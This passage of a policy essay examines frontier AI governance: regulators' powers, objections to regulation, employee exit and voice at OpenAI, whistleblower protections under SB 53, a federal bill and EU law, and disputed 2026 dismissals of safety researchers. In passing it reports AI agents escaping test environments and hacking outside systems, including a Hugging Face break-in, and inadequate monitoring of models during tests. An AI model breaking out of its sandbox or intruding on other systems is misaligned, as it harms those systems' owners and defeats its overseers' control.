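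This power gives the White House accord a little more force than it has by itself. If a signatory told customers that independent auditors had approved its controls when they had not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC's chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he would know what the companies had promised, but he would also have a political reason not to embarrass a scheme he helps run.

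Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act might not apply to harm a model causes during a test, even though it would apply if the same model caused the same harm after release.

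Officials investigating a developer's public claims can demand internal documents and question people, so they can find facts that a published report leaves out. But these investigations come after the harm, and they depend on what the company has chosen to say. A developer that makes detailed claims about its safeguards gives investigators more to prove false than one that says almost nothing. Mandatory disclosure helps because it stops silence from being the safest legal strategy.

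### Objections to stricter rules

Critics of state laws worry most about the cost of following many different ones. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues from the experience of earlier digital technologies that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", and wants a single federal law that overrides the states. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, urged Congress to adopt a national framework for similar reasons. So far, state laws for frontier developers are fairly uniform because New York and Illinois followed California's approach. A company with over $500 million in revenue can also afford to write a safety framework. The objection supports a national law, though not necessarily a weak one, and it will grow stronger if states start to set different technical standards.

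Strict rules may also delay products. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have sometimes released new models late in both places, or not at all. The AI Act cannot explain every delay, since the UK has no equivalent law.

Another objection is that governments lack the expertise to judge frontier models. Trump told reporters that it was very hard to have outsiders examine such complex systems. Experts are scarce, as the careers of the people behind the Carnegie report illustrate. Since working on it, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. But Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, so a government can hire people able to do this. A lack of expertise is a good reason to delay a licensing system until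 the regulator has staff, but not to let companies keep their test results private, because publication lets experts outside government help.

*Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that frontier developers cannot manage the risks alone, and that managing them in the industries that use AI matters as much. A hospital regulator, for example, knows more than any AI company about how a wrong diagnosis harms patients. But rules for hospitals would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's systems, so rules for industries that use AI cannot replace rules for developers.

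Some critics think regulation protects large companies from small competitors. Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* makes this argument against broad laws that could restrict AI tools for tasks such as screening and triage. SB 53 largely avoids the problem by placing its heaviest duties on large companies. Informal arrangements can also favour incumbents, because smaller companies may not get to see the terms, as they would with a public law. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leading developers met officials at the White House in August and came away with a voluntary framework that the government kept private, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it.

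The Washington Examiner also argues that overbroad rules would squander America's advantage over China, where private investment in AI is about a tenth as large. The investment lead leaves some room to pay for safety, though the lead in capability could be much narrower. How much a rule would slow American developers depends on what it requires before release. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents, which takes staff time but need not delay a model, so competition with China is a weak argument against it. Competition is a stronger argument against the MONITOR Act, under which a slow regulator could delay an American model for months while Chinese developers carried on.

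## How employees' confidence affects their companies

Employees see far more of a developer's work than outsiders do, so they are often the first to notice a problem. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards people who report financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of those rewarded had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. The figure leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem, so it doesn't measure how often internal complaints work.

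Employees also have power, because few people can train a frontier model and rival companies are eager to hire them. Fortune (2025) reports that pressure from employees and investors brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI five days after the board removed him in November 2023.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways to respond when an organisation gets worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes them slower to leave and more likely to complain first. Managers take complaints more seriously from staff who might leave, so those who would stay regardless have less influence.

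Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers think it neglects safety, and the ten most worried resign. The worried share falls from 30% to 22%, and the company loses its most determined critics. Unlike a diner who gives up on a bad restaurant, a researcher who quits a careless AI developer is still exposed to whatever it builds, which is a reason to stay and argue, or to go on arguing from outside.

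Equity makes it expensive for employees to leave. AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares that they earn over several years, and Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funding in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Shareholders also have a reason to avoid public criticism that could lower the share price. OpenAI once required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned, though The Information says it has since removed that policy. Equity may also encourage employees to raise concerns internally, since a serious accident could cost them a fortune. Going public makes it easier for staff to sell their shares and leave. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which may be prudent but could also keep unhappy employees there longer.

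Colleagues give people a reason to stay, and complaining as a group is safer than complaining alone. But when a respected team leader resigns, the rest of the team loses its spokesperson and may leave too.

Employees who believe in their company's mission can stay despite serious doubts because they expect a replacement to care less about safety. They can also become angrier than colleagues who came for the salary if the company seems to abandon that mission. Fortune (2024) suggested that a similar difference contributed to some of OpenAI's troubles. Many early employees came from AI research or safety and joined a noncommercial laboratory, while many of the hundreds who arrived after the release of ChatGPT had worked in product development, sales or marketing.

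### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to the unsigned online article *AI Culture*. Leike wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared human-level AI.

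Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then defended the company's record in a joint statement and said that nobody had a proven plan for reaching such AI safely. Neither man said how much computing power the team had received. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so a team that got very little in the first ten months could not prove that the company had broken its promise.

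An article in Lawfare argued that the resignations were a warning. If Leike, Kokotajlo and their colleague Cullen O'Keefe really thought AI could be deadly, OpenAI was perhaps the best place to make the technology safer and to warn the world if that failed. They would have left only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. The argument goes too far in Leike's case, because he joined Anthropic 13 days after resigning. His move shows he thought he could do more good there, which is a milder criticism of OpenAI. The argument is stronger for people who left without a similar job lined up.

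Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reports that the company later moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up its Preparedness team to test models for catastrophic risks, to a different research role. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led the team on readiness for human-level AI, resigned after what Fortune (2024) describes as problems over research he wanted to publish, and OpenAI disbanded his team as well. In August 2026 The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that specialists in each kind of risk all reported to its head of safety. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement in different terms. Moving safety staff closer to the people who build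 the models could even help their work, but to judge the effect, outsiders would need to know how many people and how much computing power the work has kept.

Internal documents support some of the complaints. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei from his time at OpenAI. The magazine alleged that Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had publicly championed. Notes from the time are better evidence than later memories, but both men fell out with Altman and now run competing companies.

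Worried staff have left other developers besides OpenAI. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies who warned about the technology in February, some of whom quit in protest.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

On September 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu notes that the story appeared while Altman was on stage presenting new products that could act more independently.

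AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that employees began complaining about security before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken their concerns to top executives and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it.

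OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that its main store does not contain its models' weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". It is unclear from these statements what executives did with the earlier warnings.

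In August, a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and that incident may have prompted the move after years of complaints had failed to. The complaints may also have helped by showing managers what to fix.

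Warnings can look better in hindsight. Employees of a large company warn about many things, and nobody has counted how many of the warnings at OpenAI proved wrong. The accounts also come mostly from people who were unhappy enough to talk to reporters. Still, five sources describe the same weakness in detail, and the company has since tried to repair part of it, which is fairly good evidence that the weakness existed. The accounts are weaker evidence about why executives were slow to fix it. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, blamed competition and wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

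Complaints continued after OpenAI began its repairs. In October another former safety employee publicly criticised its fast-paced culture, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI the same month of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, an accusation the company denies.

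### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of several competing AI developers made a joint public appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,171 signatures soon after its release. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. The signers ask the US government to support international work on technical tools and rules for pacing AI development. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development.

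The signers included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. A copy that the user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day lists 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signers were anonymous. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

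According to Fortune (2026), the signers asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement includes no test for when a slowdown would be necessary and no promises from the signers or their employers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI each made a request that is not in the statement. In a personal comment, Schulman said he would like developers to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Wolfe wanted more transparency about how companies train their models and use them internally.

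On its face, the statement attributes the problem to competition, describing companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Many of the personal comments also mention competition or a race. Employees who signed it were also hardly defying their leaders. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic's staff could see their chief executive's name near the top.

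A few comments come closer to criticising employers. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace pushes companies to cut corners on safety. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, thought the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. At least two signers later came into open conflict with their employers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Jasmine Wang was one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed.

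Distrust of competition is hard to separate from distrust of an employer. An employee may believe that their managers are sincere but still distrust the company in a limited way, expecting it to abandon its restraint when a rival gets ahead. The signatures are good evidence that many staff have this expectation. They are little evidence of whether staff think their managers are honest, since people who trusted the managers completely and people who did not trust them at all could both sign.

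Another letter from the same year was aimed at employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 people urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, after Anthropic had refused to remove its own limits. OpenAI still signed a deal with the Pentagon. A company can more easily welcome an appeal to the government than a demand that it turn down a customer.

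Some senior staff have gone beyond the July statement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The same weekend, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its research. Pachocki's position evidently lets him criticise the pace in public, but so far he has not persuaded the industry to change it.

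### Whether recruits can make rivals safer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that employees' choices can improve companies they never join. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He calls the wider process, which also works through customers and the media, a "Race to the Top".

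This mechanism works only if candidates care about the practice and can observe it, and if rivals would rather copy it than lose candidates. If candidates couldn't observe the practice, a rival could falsely claim to follow it. The mechanism should therefore work best for practices that are visible and easy to adopt, such as publishing a safety framework, and worst for demanding promises that a company may never have to keep.

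Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting thousands of people. He names no practice that a rival copied to compete for recruits, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The order in which companies published safety frameworks fits his account. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were asking for such documents at the same time, so recruitment may have had little to do with it. The fear of losing recruits also didn't stop four leading developers from weakening their pledges to pause.

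A good reputation can also speed up the race by drawing talented people into building more capable models. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The effect depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. Hiring a researcher who would have gone to OpenAI moves skill from one frontier developer to another, while hiring one who would have stayed at a university or refused to work on frontier models adds to the total effort.

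Critics raised this worry years ago. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Oliver Habryka, who helped run offices for AI safety researchers. He thought Anthropic's plan was to do a lot of capabilities work to earn "a seat at the table", and then be more careful than everyone else. He did not consider the plan doomed, but said it depended heavily on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Recruits who join for the company's safety practices also place that trust in its leaders when they commit their work to the company.

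The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are consistent with either view. Anthropic employees supplied nearly half of the first-day signatures, though Google and Meta employ far more people. Anthropic may attract people who worry about the pace of AI, who then work for one of the companies setting that pace. Its leaders' support for the statement may also explain much of the difference. A better test would be to compare the jobs that recruits turned down and check whether rival companies changed their practices soon after losing those recruits.

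### What surveys of staff can show

No one appears to have published a representative survey of frontier developers' staff on their confidence in their leaders or on whether internal complaints work. According to TIME, a report commissioned by the US State Department found that workers at some leading AI companies had significant concerns about safety and their leaders' incentives. The report relied on interviews, which can show what workers worry about but not how many share those worries.

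AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for the protection of AI employees, has been running an anonymous survey with Coventry University on what stops people from speaking up and how companies handle their concerns. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, who don't have to name their employer. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies. It tries to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. This doesn't make the sample representative, because people choose whether to take part, and those with a grievance or an interest in whistleblowing are probably more likely to do so.

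The survey could still identify obstacles that companies should remove, such as staff not knowing where to take a concern. To estimate how common those obstacles are, an outside body would need to invite a random sample of each company's staff and publish the response rate. It should also ask people who have raised a concern what happened next, since employees who have never needed the internal channels may trust them without good reason.

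## How whistleblowing works and when it fails

An employee's warning about a dangerous AI system helps only if the employee notices the danger, judges whether it is illegal, chooses whom to tell, convinces that person, withstands any retaliation and gets somebody to act. If each of these six steps went well 80% of the time, a figure invented for illustration, only about 26% of warnings (0.8⁶) would succeed. Making one step certain would raise the share only to about 33%, which is why a single reform can disappoint.

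### From noticing a danger to getting action

Whether an employee notices a danger depends on what they have access to. An engineer who handles a release may see that a test never happened while the safety team assumes it did. Developers also restrict information about sensitive projects, for good security reasons, so an employee who sees something alarming often sees only part of it and has to trust that colleagues are dealing with the rest. The employee usually needs a lawyer to judge whether the danger is illegal, and has to trust that showing the lawyer internal documents won't itself count as a breach of confidentiality.

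An employee's choice of channel depends on who will take the problem seriously and keep the employee's name secret. SB 53, California's transparency law, requires large developers to give their safety staff an anonymous internal channel. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and report every quarter to its directors and officers, except those the complaint accuses. An anonymous channel does little to hide the employee's identity, though, if only a few people knew about the problem.

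An official or director must in turn decide whether to believe the employee. The company holds most of the evidence and can answer with data that nobody else can check. Documents would help support the employee's account, but copying them may be grounds for dismissal. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she protested against a colleague's dismissal, described the position to a Senate hearing in 2024 as "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money", the San Francisco Public Press reports.

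A warning can get through all of this and still achieve nothing, like those that OpenAI executives dismissed before the Hugging Face break-in. According to a letter from 20 House Democrats, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The employees had noticed the right problem and told people with the power to fix it.

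### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned), according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to say they had signed it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former employees who stayed silent had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them.

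The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to vested equity, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed OpenAI to do so. His signature does not prove that he knew, because executives sign many documents they have not read closely. The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Within days OpenAI released former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

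In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signers said that secrecy terms in their contracts kept them from speaking openly about the risks. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to welcome open criticism, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who disclosed confidential information about risks to the public after other routes had failed, but accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed.

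### Dangers that break no law

The letter also exposed a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worried the signers were legal. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen it and warned the government. The federal law that covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" applies only to government employees. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's law also covers dangers to public health or safety.

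Lawmakers can close the gap by protecting warnings about danger or by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal. SB 53 does some of both. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, mainly protects warnings. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The European Union relies on making dangerous conduct illegal. Its 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act.

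| | SB 53 (California, in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU rules (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees in any role; the defence-bill version expressly adds contractors | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff |
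| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of federal law | A breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate | Managers, federal officials or Congress | The company or an authority, and the public under certain conditions |

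SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The federal bill has no such minimum.

### One skipped test under three laws

Suppose an AI company promises in its published safety framework to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, then releases a model without running the test. An engineer with no safety duties, who works on the team that delivers models to customers, finds out.

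In California, SB 53's whistleblower protections and anonymous channel don't cover the engineer. But the act expressly preserves an older section of the state's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to a government agency or a manager. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, skipping the test is probably illegal, and the older law would protect the engineer for reporting it.

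The protection depends on where the company made its promise. If the company had promised the test only in a blog post, skipping it might break no law, and the engineer could lose the protection. If the company then falsely claimed to have run the test, the engineer would again have something illegal to report, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Under the federal bill, neither the engineer's job nor where the company made the promise would matter. The engineer would need to reasonably believe that skipping the test left a substantial and specific danger. That would be fairly easy to show if the previous model had come close to giving useful help with a weapon, but harder if every earlier model had been far from doing so and the test had become a formality.

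The EU's AI Act requires testing, so skipping the test could be a breach whatever the framework promised. The engineer would need only reasonable grounds to believe this and could report it to the European Commission's AI Office. If the authorities took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, the engineer could go public and still be protected. If the public were in imminent danger, the engineer could do so at once. But the remedies come from the member states' national laws, which an engineer in Dublin could use much more easily than one dismissed by an American company in San Francisco.

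### How California narrowed its law

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer. Amendments in early September 2025, days before the final vote, limited the new protections to employees in safety roles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". It also lists a change that limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. The bill was meant to put into practice the report of an expert panel, which had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

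Several early supporters objected. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger would cause enough damage to qualify. The Public Press found that SB 53 protected fewer people, in fewer circumstances, than the laws for aviation, cars and railways.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes. His spokesman told Winshell the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener defended the law as the first he knew of to protect people who report unsafe practices that break no law, although the San Francisco Public Press found that other safety-critical industries had such protection years ago. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored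 the bill, defended it more fully. He said protecting too many people would lead some to use the law unfairly against companies, and that the companies had a real interest in keeping trade secrets.

The law requires a safety employee to have only "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a danger from a foreseeable and material risk. The employee does not have to prove that the disaster would occur, so the paper goes too far in claiming that the law protects almost nobody until harm has happened. The critics are right that the threshold is high, since a danger likely to kill 20 people would not reach it.

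SB 53's new protections would not cover contractors, which may be the more serious weakness. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for eleven months on platforms where outside contractors tested its models. Some of those contractors were well placed to notice that the models answered questions they should have refused.

### What other industries show

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the responsible regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

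Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where the government is often the victim, a federal law lets employees sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries, and found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous suits. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in many other ways. The study could also count only frauds that somebody eventually exposed.

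The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended whistleblower rewards to violations of securities law. A person whose information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), compared companies newly exposed to these rewards with companies where state laws already offered similar ones. Accounting fraud became 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies relative to the others.

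Protection without rewards has a poorer record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of public companies a right to complain about retaliation. The law professor Richard Moberly examined its first three years in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) and found that only 3.6% of complainants won at the first stage and 6.5% of those who appealed won. Some complaints were probably weak, but Moberly found that officials rejected many on narrow legal grounds, such as whether the law covered the employee. SB 53's definition of a covered employee could lead to similar disputes.

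None of the three AI laws and bills in the table offers a reward. If SB 53 offered 30% of the fine, the most a whistleblower could receive for a single violation would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. An AI employee could qualify for an SEC reward if the developer had misled its investors about safety. But a fraud that has already happened is easier to prove than a danger that may never materialise, so evidence from accounting probably overstates how well rewards would work for AI.

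### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. The company told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the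 researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They answered the accusations they knew of one by one:

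- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules for the investigation as it went along.
- **Balesni** was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. He said senior people knew about the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
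- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She said she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

They also denied leaking details of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, and said nobody had asked them about a board memo mentioned in rumours. They worried that colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

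Some of these statements are compatible, since OpenAI may not have objected to Korbak's contact with METR but seriously objected to how he handled it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then, two days after signing the White House accord, fired people for doing so. That conclusion is hasty, because a promise to give an auditor access does not entitle each employee to decide what the auditor sees. But the promise does oblige the company to tell employees clearly what they may share, and the researchers say the rules were unclear.

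The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI what they had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. The researchers' letter does not say that they reported a catastrophic danger or a breach of law. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood Research, which are not on its list of recipients. So even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak for speaking to METR, that might have been legal under SB 53.

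### Retaliation or a real breach

Cases like this are hard to judge from outside because the same act can be both a warning and a breach of confidentiality. An employee who emails an evaluator a worrying test result may be doing both. The company holds the messages and has reasons not to publish them, including the employee's privacy and possible lawsuits. The employee knows what they sent but often cannot prove it, especially if the messages have disappeared.

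Earlier dismissals at OpenAI don't establish whether the company punishes critics. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it dismissed two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaking. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. A company that punishes critics would have a series of disputes like these, but a fair one might too, because safety staff talk to outsiders more than most employees do and have more chances to break the rules about it.

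The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people for the same conduct. If 40 employees used disappearing messages with outsiders and the company dismissed only three who had pressed it on safety, the rule would look like a pretext. If it dismissed everyone it caught, the researchers' case would be much weaker. A court applying SB 53 would consider nearly the same question. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A real breach is therefore not a complete defence if the company would have overlooked it in someone else.

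A retired judge, or another neutral person acceptable to both sides, could apply the same test without a lawsuit. The company would put its accusations in writing, and the judge would read the messages and the records of comparable cases in private. The employee would get a chance to reply. The judge would then publish a short finding, without confidential details, on whether the breach happened and whether it explained the dismissal. Until then, the company could suspend the employee on full pay and cut off access to its systems, which would protect its secrets without punishing the employee.

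Developers have secrets worth protecting. A leak could help a thief steal model weights, show criminals an unrepaired security hole or give a competitor a valuable training method. It can also damage safety work. Korbak and colleagues said the article about Astra undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. These risks are a strong reason to stop employees from publishing whatever they like, but a weak reason to stop them from reporting confidentially to an authority. California already exempts whistleblower reports to its attorney general from its public records law.

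A developer could also publish a list of the outside bodies that staff may consult and what they may share with each. The researchers asked OpenAI for rules of this kind. Such a list would make it harder for someone who sent secrets elsewhere to blame unclear rules, and harder for a company to claim a breach when it dismissed someone for using an approved channel.

Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that is legal does not get that immunity, so even if another law protected their job, they could be sued over the secrets in their report. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to confidential warnings of substantial and specific danger.

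## How distrust between developers affects the race

A developer that distrusts a rival has two reasons to hurry. It may fear what the rival would do with the most powerful AI, and so want to build it first. This fear was one reason OpenAI was founded. Or the developer may be willing to slow down, but expect the rival to promise to do the same and then not do it.

### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

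In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did. If so, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this and other messages released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and on the company's blog. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that, according to two co-founders, Musk worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could use AI to create a dictatorship.

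This fear affected how fast OpenAI tried to move. Musk wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. He told Greg Brockman to offer recruits more money because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI soon raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each.

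Musk gave another reason in court in 2026. He said he once asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived (Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026)). The emails are better evidence because they were not written for a court, while Musk was recalling an old conversation in a lawsuit he wanted to win.

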